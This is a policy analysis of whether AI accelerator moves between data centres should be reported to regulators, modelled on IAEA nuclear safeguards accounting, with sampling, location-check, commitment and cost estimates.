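Sampling works well for detecting large diversions but not small ones. If only the eight accelerators of the missing server were absent, a sample of 300 would have a 2.4% chance of including any of them. At site B, with 769 servers on its books and one absent, inspectors would have to check 731 servers for a 95% chance of finding the discrepancy, so they might as well count all of them.

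Inspectors also need a larger sample to detect a diversion of the same size in a larger population. To detect the diversion of 1,000 accelerators from the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, they would need to sample about 60,000. That is only 0.3% of the total, but they would have to draw the sample from sites all over the world.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always notice when a sampled accelerator is missing. An operator might hide its absence by putting a forged label on an old chip. If this fooled inspectors half the time, the probability of detection with 300 checks would fall from 95% to about 78%, and inspectors would need roughly 600 checks to restore it. The calculation also assumes that the operator does not learn which accelerators will be checked early enough to bring them back.

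A sample is only as reliable as the list inspectors draw it from, so transfer reports matter most at this step. Suppose no accelerators have been diverted, but the operator has moved 1,152 of the 100,000 from site A to site B and not yet reported it. A sample of 300 would include three or four of the moved accelerators on average. The inspectors would find empty spaces at site A and be told that the hardware was at site B. They could not distinguish this from a real diversion until somebody had checked site B, because an operator that had diverted the hardware could give the same answer.

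### Locating an accelerator by network delay

An accelerator could also help prove its own location. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers at known places send it a message and measure how long the reply takes. The accelerator signs the reply with a private key, a secret number stored in the chip, so another machine cannot answer in its place.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. It has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres:

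maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a checking server is 60 kilometres from site B and the accelerator's reply takes 1.5 milliseconds. The accelerator must then be within 150 kilometres of the server. The true distance is shorter because cables rarely run straight and equipment takes time to respond. If site A is 400 kilometres from site B, it is at least 340 kilometres from the server, and a reply from there would take at least 3.4 milliseconds, so the check rules out site A. Several checking servers narrow the area further, because the accelerator must be within range of all of them.

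An operator can make an accelerator seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can make it seem closer only by using a faster route than fibre, such as a radio link. Inspectors could allow for this by using the speed of light in air in their calculations, which would widen each circle by half.

The location check is precise enough to distinguish distant cities, and often countries, if a checking server is near enough, but it is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring buildings. If sites A and B are ten kilometres apart, the delay differs by at most 0.1 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network equipment could hide. The June shipment might therefore not show up in the location data, although it crossed a reporting boundary. Scher and Thiergart consider the coarseness an advantage because the check needs to reveal only a general location.

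Somebody who extracted the private key could install it in a machine at site B, which would answer correctly while the accelerator ran in a warehouse elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that chips will need better protection against tampering before the method is used. They also note that the method requires new chips or an extra processor beside existing ones, so it would not cover today's chips unless they were refitted.

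Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year. As introduced, the bill would require location verification on controlled AI chips before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not apply to moves between two sites inside the United States.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that would let data center operators monitor their accelerators, including their location. The software could help an honest company find a misplaced server, but a smuggler would not install it, and a government could not rely on it as a register unless the law made it compulsory.

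### What transfer reports add to readable identifiers

If all these problems were solved and every accelerator reported its identifier and approximate location once a day, a regulator could reconstruct many moves without asking anyone. On 17 June, 1,152 accelerators at site A would stop reporting. On 1 July, after installation, 1,144 of them would report from site B.

For two weeks in between, the regulator would know only that it was receiving no signals from 1,152 accelerators, which might be on a truck, in storage, switched off or in a warehouse without an outside network connection. A report of the shipment would explain why the signals had stopped, give a date by which they should resume, and name the party that must account for the accelerators if they do not. By 22 June, site B's receipt would narrow the problem to one server, nine days before signals from the accelerators could.

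The receipt would matter less once the hardware was running, because software could compare the identifiers at site B with site A's list and fill in most of the entry. The shipment report would be harder to replace, because without it a regulator who saw 1,152 accelerators disappear would have to either wait or send an inspector after every planned shutdown.

Reports would also still be needed to tell neighbouring campuses apart, to cover accelerators that are broken or too old for location checks, and to keep the sampling list up to date. They are less useful against an operator who is willing to lie. A report commits the operator to a dated statement, but the operator risks little by making a false one if no inspector ever checks it.

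## How much detail a report on accelerators should carry

Site A could report the June shipment in a single line or in more than a thousand. A longer report lets the regulator identify exactly what is missing, but it contains more mistakes to resolve and reveals more about the operator's business.

### Four ways to report the June shipment

The report could have one line for the whole consignment, one for each server, or one for each accelerator. Site A could also report the change in its stock once a month instead of reporting individual shipments.

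| Unit | Lines from site A | Reports in the fixed format | What the regulator can tell when a server is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consignment | 1 | 1 | One server with eight accelerators did not arrive |
| Server | 144 | 2 | Which server did not arrive |
| Accelerator | 1,152 | 12 | Which eight accelerators did not arrive |
| Monthly net total | 1 | 1 | Site A lost eight more than site B gained, if neither had other changes |

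The fixed format of Code 10 has only two columns for the entry number, so each report can hold at most 99 entries. Cain and colleagues advise stopping at 90 to leave room for later additions, which would raise the accelerator list to 13 reports. Site B would need about as many for its receipt. The limit is left over from punched cards and has little to do with storage needs today. At 80 characters a line, the whole list of 1,152 accelerators takes up about 92 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

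A single line can describe the shipment because all the accelerators fit one description and the fixed format has four digits for the number of items in a batch. If the regulator preferred a line per server, it would need a way to link the 144 lines. The inventory change form in Britain's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* does this with a transaction number shared by all lines about the same physical transaction.

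The monthly net total is the weakest of the four. If site A receives 1,152 new accelerators from a supplier in the same month, its net change for June is zero and its report doesn't show the shipment to site B. The IAEA also receives totals, but it keeps increases and decreases separate. In the IAEA's model for the labelled format, the material balance report, which summarizes an area's accounts for a period, has one entry for total domestic shipments and another for total domestic receipts.

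Even these gross totals only supplement the batch entries. The 2016 IAEA guide describes a facility whose physical inventory taking revealed a large, unexpected gap. The list of individual changes helped trace the gap to a shipment of natural uranium fuel that somebody had recorded as low-enriched uranium. With totals alone, the facility would have known the size of the gap but had to look elsewhere for the cause.

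Site totals are still useful for deciding which data centers to monitor. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty could leave out sites with few AI chips. They also warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites.

### What goes to the IAEA and what stays at the plant

Nuclear accounting keeps different levels of detail in different records. The IAEA receives entries by batch, and the facility attachment specifies how operators group items into batches. The operator keeps a longer list of every inventory item in the area. Inspectors use this list to sort the stock into similar groups and draw samples.

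An inspector can therefore start from a line in a state's report, find the plant's record behind it and walk to the item. Because plants often do not record the line numbers that the IAEA uses, the IAEA guide advises them to number their own records so that somebody can match those records to the report.

Reports on accelerators could divide the detail the same way. The State authority would get one line for the June shipment, with the model and the count, while site A and site B would each keep the list of 1,152 or 1,144 serial numbers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines, but does not recommend, a more demanding system in which states would declare every advanced AI chip individually to an international organisation.

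Nuclear practice offers some support for Baker's version, because each fuel assembly at a power reactor may be its own batch. The IAEA then receives a line for every assembly, and the nearest equivalent for accelerators would be a line for every server. But a reactor core holds a few hundred assemblies, while a data center may hold thousands of servers. A single spent fuel assembly can contain more than a kilogram of plutonium, so a handful are enough to matter. By contrast, the server missing from the June shipment would take four years to reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

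### Repairs, spares and broken accelerators

The case for a line per server weakens further once accelerators start to fail. Suppose a technician at site B replaces a faulty accelerator with a spare from the shelf and sends the faulty one to a workshop in another town. Three weeks later the workshop sends a replacement, which goes on the shelf. Two accelerators have crossed the campus boundary, one in each direction, and two have moved into or out of a server.

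Nuclear operators face a similar situation when they exchange individual fuel pins, the thin rods that make up an assembly. Some facility attachments require a report of each exchange, even though the pin stays in the same area. The operator enters a decrease in one batch under the code RM and an equal increase in another under RP. The area's total stays the same, and the IAEA can follow the pin.

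If each server were a batch in an accelerator register, each repair would need two such pairs of entries, one for the spare that goes into the server and one for the faulty unit that comes out. A campus with 50,000 accelerators that replaces one in a hundred each month would file 2,000 entries a month about hardware that had not left the site. If a batch were instead all accelerators of one model and condition on the campus, the operator would only have to update its own item list and report the monthly total that changed from "working" to "faulty".

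The accelerators that go to the workshop and come back do need a report, but a single monthly report can cover them, as with the laboratory shipments in the EU. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, also lets a state combine small changes into one batch and report them as one change, if the subsidiary arrangements allow it.

Small changes can be combined, but they must still be reported. The IAEA requires a state to report every batch, even one whose weight rounds to zero, such as the guide's example of a solution containing 0.4 grams of natural uranium. An accelerator rule could similarly let site B report "40 faulty accelerators to the workshop in June" in one line, with the 40 serial numbers and dates in its item list.

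The item list should also include spares and broken units. An operator could label working accelerators "faulty" and keep them for later use, so inspectors should include units with that label in their samples and test some of them. Under nuclear rules, an operator cannot close an area's accounts while waste it has set aside is still stored there. Similarly, a data center that closes should have to show where its last broken accelerators went.

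A repair can also change the number printed on an accelerator's circuit board, because the workshop may put the chip on a new board. Any number stored in the chip stays the same, so the item list should use that number where software can read it, and keep the old board number next to the new one. The IAEA guide gives the same advice for batches that a receiver renames.

### How many reports a country would produce

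A rough estimate shows how much the choice of unit matters. It assumes a country with ten million accelerators, about half the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide, and uses the campus as the reporting boundary. Operators publish little about how often they move hardware between sites, so the shares in the table are also assumptions.

At least one public figure is available for repairs. Meta reported in 2024 that the 16,384 H100s training its Llama 3 model had 220 faults in the accelerators or their memory over 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of accelerators would develop a fault each year. Some faults need only a restart, and technicians repair others on site, so 9% is the high assumption.

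| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Accelerators moved to another campus each year | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Accelerators sent away for repair each year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Number of campuses | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
| **Entries a year** | | | |
| Monthly net total per campus | 2,400 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Line per consignment, repairs combined monthly | 10,000 | 25,000 | 99,000 |
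| Line per server, repaired accelerators listed singly | 425,000 | 1.7 million | 4.0 million |
| Line per accelerator | 600,000 | 2.6 million | 6.6 million |

In the middle case, operators move 500,000 accelerators to other campuses. If each shipment is the size of the June one, this takes 434 shipments and 868 entries, because the sender and receiver each file one. Each campus also sends faulty accelerators to a workshop once a month and receives replacements once a month. With both ends reporting, this adds four entries a month per campus, or 24,000 a year for 500 campuses. If operators instead list every accelerator separately, the relocations need 1 million entries and the 400,000 repairs need 1.6 million.

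The estimate leaves out new accelerators being shipped to their first data center. A register would have to record these shipments even if it ignored all later moves, and in a year of rapid construction, new accelerators could outnumber relocated ones.

Nearly all the entries in the consignment version are for repairs. Relocations matter most to a regulator worried about hidden computing capacity, and in the middle case they come to fewer than three entries a day, so a small office could read every one. The NRC estimates that its own transfer form takes 1 hour and 15 minutes. At that rate, all 25,000 entries would take about 31,000 hours, or the work of about 17 full-time employees nationwide, though software would probably do most of it.

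A database can easily hold 2.6 million lines a year, but people have to investigate the errors. If one entry in a thousand contains a mistake, the accelerator version produces 2,600 discrepancies a year and the consignment version 25. Most would be trivial, and an office that investigates all 2,600 may miss a serious one.

The IAEA reports that it had 848 safeguards staff in 2023 and that its safeguards covered 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations worldwide. The 500 campuses in the middle case would be more than a third as many reporting sites, all in one country.

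### Two registers that list every item

Governments have run registers that track individual items of other dangerous goods. The National Source Tracking System, which the NRC opened at the end of 2008, covers the more dangerous radioactive sources in the United States, such as those used in hospitals for radiotherapy and in factories to sterilise equipment. When licensees make, ship, receive or dispose of a source, they must report its manufacturer, model and serial number by the close of the next business day. Every January they compare their holdings with the register. In the 2010s it listed more than 70,000 sources held by about 1,400 licensees.

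The system shows that next-day reporting by serial number is workable for tens of thousands of items. Ten million accelerators would be more than a hundred times as many. The reason for listing each item is also stronger for these radioactive sources than for accelerators, because a single stolen source can kill someone who handles it without protection. The NRC also runs the register for its own country and does not have to show the serial numbers to a rival.

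The United States and Russia exchanged the serial numbers of every missile and heavy bomber covered by New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. They exchanged full lists twice a year and sent notices in between, for example when a missile moved from one base to another. Inspectors could then read a serial number at a base and compare it with the list.

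By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices of all kinds, or about 2,000 a year. That is less than a tenth of the entries in the middle case for consignments. Each side could deploy at most 700 missiles and bombers, and a single missile could destroy a city, so both had good reason to track each one. The arrangement still depended on politics. Baker notes that the two governments suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that Russia later suspended its participation during its invasion of Ukraine.

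### What serial numbers reveal

A line with the date, the two sites, the model and the count shows how much computing capacity an operator is moving and where. The regulator needs this information, and it covers most of what a limit on training requires. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which a data center accounts for what its chips have been doing and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The 1,144 accelerators that reached site B provide about 824,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, which the regulator can calculate without their serial numbers.

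Serial numbers let someone trace a machine across different records. Suppose a manufacturer's sales files show that an AI company bought the 144 servers, and a leaked register shows the same servers at a campus where many companies rent space. A competitor who matched the two would know where the AI company trains its models, and a later entry would show the company moving out. A saboteur could use the same match to choose which crates to tamper with in transit.

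Serial numbers can also reveal how many accelerators a manufacturer has made. If it numbers them consecutively from 1, and somebody sees a random sample of k numbers of which the highest is m, a good estimate of the total is:

total ≈ m + m/k − 1

If there are 100 serial numbers and the highest is 505,000, the estimated total is about 510,000. Allied statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. A manufacturer can defeat it by assigning serial numbers at random, but random numbers can still be used to track a particular machine.

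Baker expects owners of AI chips to resist verification for fear of spies and saboteurs, but thinks governments could manage the problem. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The nuclear comparison applies better to the locations of chips than to their serial numbers, because a power station is hard to hide anyway, while an owner can keep a list that connects machines to customers as a commercial secret.

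The IAEA guide describes one practical compromise for sensitive nuclear data. A state's security rules prohibited sending such data electronically, so it handed inspectors a compact disc at each inspection, with a letter confirming that the data came from the state. A data center could likewise show its item list only to inspectors on site, but the operator could then change the list before the inspectors arrive.

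### Committing to a list without handing it over

The electronic mailboxes at some fuel plants already solve part of this problem, because the operator cannot alter an entry after depositing it. But the mailbox contains the data itself, whereas with a cryptographic commitment the operator would give the regulator only a short code that binds the operator to the contents of the list.

The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change in the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Suppose site B has installed the June servers and now lists 6,144 accelerators. It would proceed as follows:

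1. Site B writes one line per accelerator, with its serial number, model, server, position and condition.
2. It adds a long random number to each line and calculates the line's hash. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely serial numbers, hash them and look for a match.
3. It joins the 6,144 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 3,072. It repeats this until a single hash remains, after 13 rounds. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last hash its root.
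4. It sends the regulator the root, the number of lines and the total for each model by the reporting deadline.
5. After receiving the root, the regulator picks 300 line numbers at random.
6. For each of these lines, site B discloses the text, the random number and the hashes needed to recalculate the root, at most 13 of them.
7. An inspector recalculates the root. If it matches the one on file, the line has not changed since the deadline, and the inspector goes to the rack and reads the accelerator's number.

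The other 5,844 lines remain secret. The order of the steps matters because an operator that knew the 300 line numbers in advance could report those lines truthfully and falsify the rest.

The same technique would work for the June shipment. On 17 June, site A reports one consignment of 144 servers and 1,152 accelerators, together with the root of its packing list, and sends the list itself to site B. On 22 June, site B finds 143 servers, compares them with the list and identifies the missing one. The company then reveals that server's lines to the regulator, which can check that they were on the list when the truck left, so the company cannot claim that the missing server was an old one it had already scrapped. The regulator learns the serial numbers of the eight missing accelerators but not those of the other 1,144.

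A commitment proves only that the operator has not changed the list. If the list was false from the start, inspectors still have to find that out on site.

Secret lists also make it harder to notice when two sites list the same accelerator. A computer could find the duplicate by comparing open lists, but the random numbers used in commitments make the two hashes different. One remedy is to require every site to sort its list by serial number. When inspectors sample an accelerator at site B, site A can then show that the accelerator is not on its own list by opening the two neighbouring lines between which the serial number would fall. This works only if the lists are in order, so inspectors would have to spot-check the order too.

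The list would also become less secret with each check. If the regulator opened 300 random lines at site B every month, it would have seen about 45% of the list after a year. Inspectors could limit this by viewing the opened lines on site and recording only whether each one passed.

The method would cause the most difficulty for the police. If they found an accelerator in a smuggler's warehouse, an open register would give its last reported location within seconds. With commitments, they would have to ask the manufacturer who bought it and then ask each later owner to open the relevant line. An operator might also claim to have lost its list or the random numbers, without which nobody can check the commitments, so the rules would have to treat any line that an operator cannot open as a missing accelerator.

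## Arguments for and against reporting domestic moves of accelerators

Instead of requiring transfer reports, a government could track accelerators by keeping a register that operators update on fixed dates, requiring approval before each move, or requiring chips whose location can be verified.

### Who proposes which rule

In its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked the Commerce Department to keep a register of every large cluster of advanced chips in the United States, down to the individual chip. A cluster would count as large at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, so neither site A nor site B would be included. Separately, US data centers would report the type and number of their chips, update the figures regularly and give prompt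 notice of significant acquisitions. An operator that moves its own servers isn't acquiring any, so the June shipment might show up only in the next update.

Nuclear rules require paired reports after material moves between domestic facilities, one for the shipping facility and one for the receiving facility. Proposals that cite the IAEA as a model for compute governance seldom ask for such reports when an operator moves its own hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likens its proposed registry to IAEA safeguards, but the registry would collect production volumes and sales records from the chip industry. Under *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers, so moves after the last sale would go unreported. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) comes closer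 with a registry, taken from earlier work, that would require reporting of possession, transfer and decommissioning. A government that adopted it would have to specify whether a move between two sites of one company counts as a transfer.

Scher and colleagues want advance notice and approval of every move. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests requiring new chips to prove their location securely in order to function.

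### The same servers counted at two sites

The double count described earlier is one test of the four rules. In it, the operator hides the 144 servers in a warehouse, reports that they reached site B, and borrows 144 others from site A whenever inspectors visit site B.

If operators only have to update a register periodically, lending servers from one site to another breaks no rule. If an inspector at site B recognises serial numbers from site A, the operator can say that it moved the servers yesterday and will update the register in September.

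If every move needs a pair of reports, the operator cannot report the loan without revealing that 1,152 accelerators are missing. The reports would raise site B's books from 6,152 to 7,304 accelerators, but the building would hold only 6,152. The operator therefore has to hide two truck trips, one in each direction, every time inspectors come. Requiring advance approval adds little, because an operator willing to hide a trip will hide it under either rule. It does help if there is a camera at the gate, since loading a truck without approval is already a violation.

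Location checks work best in this case. The accelerators in the warehouse must either answer from the wrong place or stay silent, so the regulator gets 23,848 correct answers instead of 25,000 and can detect the discrepancy without sending anyone. The check fails if the warehouse is close to site B or if the operator has copied the chips' private keys. The operator may also claim that the silent accelerators are switched off, and then someone has to check in person.

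### Servers diverted on the road

If the truck, or part of its load, goes to an undeclared site, the reporting rules matter when the loss is small or the operator is involved. An honest operator that loses $36 million of hardware will call the police whatever the rules are.

A periodic register can take months to reveal that accelerators are missing. The draft treaty allows 90 days between updates, and the abandoned US rule of January 2025 would have allowed about six months. If all 1,152 accelerators disappeared just after an update, they could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and 1.8 × 10^25 in six months. These totals are about nine and 18 times the amount the draft treaty bans.

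If the sending and receiving sites both report each transfer, a missing server shows up within days as a shipment with no matching receipt. An operator complicit in the diversion would need the receiving site to sign for servers that never arrived, and a count there could expose the false receipt. Advance notice lets inspectors count servers at both loading docks, but it does not verify what arrived if they don't attend. Baker outlines stronger measures for the journey, including continuous video surveillance and GPS devices on the vehicles. These would suit a few large shipments a week but would be excessive for a courier carrying one faulty accelerator.

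*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that a large number of chips going offline would alert the authorities to an evasion attempt. But chips also go offline when they are trucked between sites, so without shipment reports, honest moves would set off the same alarm. The rule in *The Closing Window* avoids this problem because a chip that cannot prove its location does not run. It is the only one of the rules that would make stolen hardware worthless, leaving a thief with 1,152 useless boards. But it would apply only to new chips, and the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted would still work anywhere.

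### A site that grows past its limit

The third violation involves no hidden hardware. Suppose an agreement allows at most 6,000 accelerators per site. Site B has 5,000, and the 143 servers that arrive on 22 June add 1,144, bringing the total to 6,144.

Under a quarterly register, an operator can move the servers to site B on 1 July and send them back in late September without any update showing more than 5,000. With paired reports, the regulator adds the receipt to site B's stock and sees the excess a day after the servers arrive. Advance approval is the only rule on the list that lets the regulator prevent the violation, because it can refuse the move. Location checks reveal the excess once the servers are running, unless sites A and B are too close together for the checks to tell them apart.

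| Rule | Same servers counted at A and B | Servers diverted on the road | Site B passes 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic register | Missed unless inspectors count both sites at once | Found at the next update or count | Missed if the excess leaves before the update |
| Paired reports | Operator must hide two truck trips per visit | Found within days, unless site B files a false receipt | Found the day after arrival |
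| Advance approval | Operator must hide two truck trips per visit | Found at the dock if inspectors attend | Stopped before departure |
| Location checks | Found remotely, unless the warehouse is nearby | Signals stop, as they do on any honest move | Found remotely, unless A and B are neighbours |

All four fail if the operator leaves the servers in place and connects the sites with a fast link, which would join 25,000 accelerators into one cluster.

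### The case for reports

Transfer reports keep the register accurate between counts. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a country has ten million accelerators and operators move 500,000 of them to another campus each year. With quarterly updates and no transfer reports, an average of 62,500 accelerators would be away from their registered address. An inspector who sampled 300 would find about two missing because of legal moves. If someone had diverted 1,000 accelerators, the same sample would have only a 3% chance of including any of them. Inspectors would spend nearly all their follow-up visits on legally moved hardware, and diverted accelerators would be hard to distinguish from it.

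With next-day reports, only a few thousand entries would be out of date at any time, and a sample of 300 would usually include none of them. The moving rate is an assumption, but even at the low estimate of 1% a year, a register updated quarterly would have the wrong address for 12,500 accelerators on average.

The reports also require both the sending and receiving sites to account for a move, which makes a violation easier to prove. Inspectors have to find the hardware to prove a diversion, but they can prove a false receipt just by showing that the receiving site did not have the servers it signed for. This advantage is smaller when one company runs both sites.

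A third record can make up for some of that weakness. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors take a random sample of exported chips and trace each one through contracts, bills of lading, internal transfer forms, shipping manifests, transport logs and the receiving site's intake records. The June shipment would produce most of the same documents. If an outside haulier carried the servers, the manifest would come from a company with no reason to lie, and the operator would need the haulier's help to fake the move.

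Reporting should add little work, since operators and hauliers already keep such records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the companies in the chip trade as "fully capable of tracking and reporting these transfers". That is plausible for large firms, but the paper asserts it without measuring the cost. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, however, considers it infeasible to trace every chip's full path, particularly because liability is hard to establish once third parties resell the chips. Domestic moves of an operator's own chips are easier to track because the owner stays the same and there may be only one haulier.

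### Whether the nuclear comparison holds at all

Some authors reject the nuclear model for AI outright. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) says the two technologies are very different and the model "would not work at all well for AI". Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-by-sector governance of AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more specifically that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no equivalent.

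On the other side, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and know reliably where the chips are. It compares computing power, which largely determines what an AI system can do, to the quantity of fissile material, which influences a weapon's yield.

The critics mostly object to creating a whole institution, an IAEA for AI. Reporting hardware moves borrows only a bookkeeping method, and accelerators, unlike capabilities, can be counted. But the point about capabilities does weaken the comparison with yield. Training methods keep improving, so the same accelerators become more dangerous over time, while a kilogram of plutonium does not. Even a perfectly balanced register would therefore be no evidence that AI is under control.

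Horowitz and Kahn's worry about distraction is harder to answer, because it depends on what officials would otherwise do. A domestic reporting office might need only a couple of dozen people, whereas a treaty with inspectors would take up far more of a government's attention.

### Computing that moves over a network

An operator needs days to truck 144 servers from data center A to data center B, but it can redirect their computing capacity over a network almost immediately. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make several deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, verification would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

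*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues instead that a chip registry is especially effective against distributed training. Somebody who spreads a training run over 50 small sites still has to put accelerators in all 50, and a registry with reported transfers shows where they went. The paper also discusses a direct countermeasure called "fixed set", which allows high-bandwidth communication only within groups of chips approved in advance. This would block the exchanges between sites that DiLoCo, a method for training over slow links, depends on.

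The draft treaty covers networks in its definition of a cluster. Chips in separate places count as one cluster if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. The treaty's inspectorate could also restrict the bandwidth between chips. Neither measure relies on transfer reports, so the objection is correct that reports cannot enforce a limit on cluster size. The regulator can only use them to learn which hardware is available to be linked.

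### Accelerators that age

Nuclear-style accounting seems odd for AI chips that their owners will soon scrap. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of AI chips at only a few years. This short life cycle is one reason their draft presumes approval for transfers of chips between members but not for transfers of chip-making machines.

However, owners usually retire accelerators that still work, because newer ones are cheaper to run. If 9% fail each year, the high assumption used earlier for repairs, and nobody repairs them, three quarters would still work after three years. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the operations needed to reach a given capability. If that trend continued, the operations needed would fall 27-fold over the same three years, and a hidden stock of H100s would be about 20 times as useful for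 reaching that capability as on the day it disappeared.

The same stock would be much less useful for keeping up with rivals who have newer chips. The effect of ageing therefore depends on a treaty's purpose. Old errors in the register gradually stop mattering if the treaty is meant to stop one country from getting ahead, but they matter more over time if it is meant to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability.

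### One server and one bomb

The IAEA's benchmark for a first nuclear weapon is 8 kilograms of plutonium, whereas the eight accelerators in one missing server would need four years to reach the draft treaty's limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher threshold, considering only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that verification does not intrude on smaller activities. By that standard, an operator would have to lose 250 servers, containing 2,000 accelerators, before the loss mattered.

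Under the draft treaty, far fewer missing servers would be enough for a banned run, since 17 servers hold about 130 H100s, which can perform 10^24 operations in 90 days. The objection is a good reason not to treat a single missing server like missing plutonium, but the regulator should still record the loss, because it can only notice the seventeenth missing server if it has kept track of the first 16. How low the reporting threshold should be depends on which limit governments adopt, and the two proposals differ by more than a factor of ten.

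### Reports that help an attacker

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft counts it as an advantage that chips in declared facilities are easier to watch and, if a state breaks the agreement, to disable. But a government that fears an attack would see the register of those facilities as a list of targets, a problem that secrecy rules cannot fully solve. Iran has cited the threat of further strikes as a reason for not returning to normal inspections.

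The register reveals little about where large data centers are, since their buildings and power supply already make them easy to find. The date a valuable load will be on the road is more sensitive. If an operator must give 14 days' notice, that date is on file while a thief or saboteur can still use it. If the operator reports the day after the load leaves, the truck may still be on its way, but an attacker has much less time to plan. This objection therefore counts more heavily against advance approval than against paired reports, and delayed publication and cryptographic commitments can reduce the remaining risk.

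### Data centers that never report

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that large clusters will very likely be known and monitored under an agreement, and that covert violators might use small secret data centers. The owners of these secret data centers will not file transfer reports. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones.

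But a secret site has to get its accelerators from somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks each new chip from fabrication until its installation in a controlled facility. If this system worked, the main remaining source would be hardware later removed from declared sites, and transfer reports cover those moves. *The Closing Window* suggests selling fewer accelerators directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. This would leave fewer sites to watch, but it would make small users depend on the large cloud companies.

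A regulator depends more on noticing when accelerators leave a data center because they are hard to find once hidden. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares power monitoring to sampling for these particles, but the June shipment would draw only a little over one megawatt, as many ordinary buildings do.

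### Military data centers

Nuclear accounts have a code for material that goes to the armed forces. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state may use nuclear material for military purposes other than explosives, such as fueling submarine reactors. When a site ships material domestically for such a use, outside safeguards, it enters SN instead of SD. If the material comes back, the receiving site enters RN. The IAEA's model text requires an operator to name the receiver only when it ships to another material balance area or abroad, so an SN entry can leave the destination blank.

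Under INFCIRC/153, a state that wants to suspend safeguards on nuclear material for a military activity must tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives during the suspension. It must also keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. The IAEA has to agree to the timing and reporting arrangements, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

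If site A sent the 144 servers to a military data center, it could report 1,152 accelerators under SN without giving an address. The civilian accounts would still balance, and other governments would know that the unmonitored military stock had grown by 1,152.

For accelerators, though, this exemption would be a much bigger loophole. A navy would have to process submarine fuel before using it in a bomb, but a military data center could start a banned training run the day it installed the servers and pass the draft treaty's limit in about ten days. A cap on the exempt stock would not help, because keeping an army below 10^24 operations a year would limit it to about 32 H100s.

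Scher and colleagues do not exempt military data centers in their draft agreement. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, but would still have to show that they were not doing prohibited training. Scher and colleagues concede in the draft's commentary that different procedures for different sites could weaken the agreement if states saw them as unfair.

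Harack and colleagues also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover that work. They expect that five years of serious effort could make rules on data center computing verifiable, but that rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be verifiable only to a limited degree. Even locating the hardware could be difficult. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists where computing capacity is located as an open research question, partly because some of it may be in sensitive military facilities.

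The United States and China have little experience with the SN code, which marks shipments to non-safeguarded activities, because nuclear-weapon states can keep their military programs out of safeguards. If they refused any monitoring of military data centers, a treaty between them could limit only civilian training. Each side could then learn from SN entries how many accelerators the other had moved to unmonitored sites, if the other reported them honestly.
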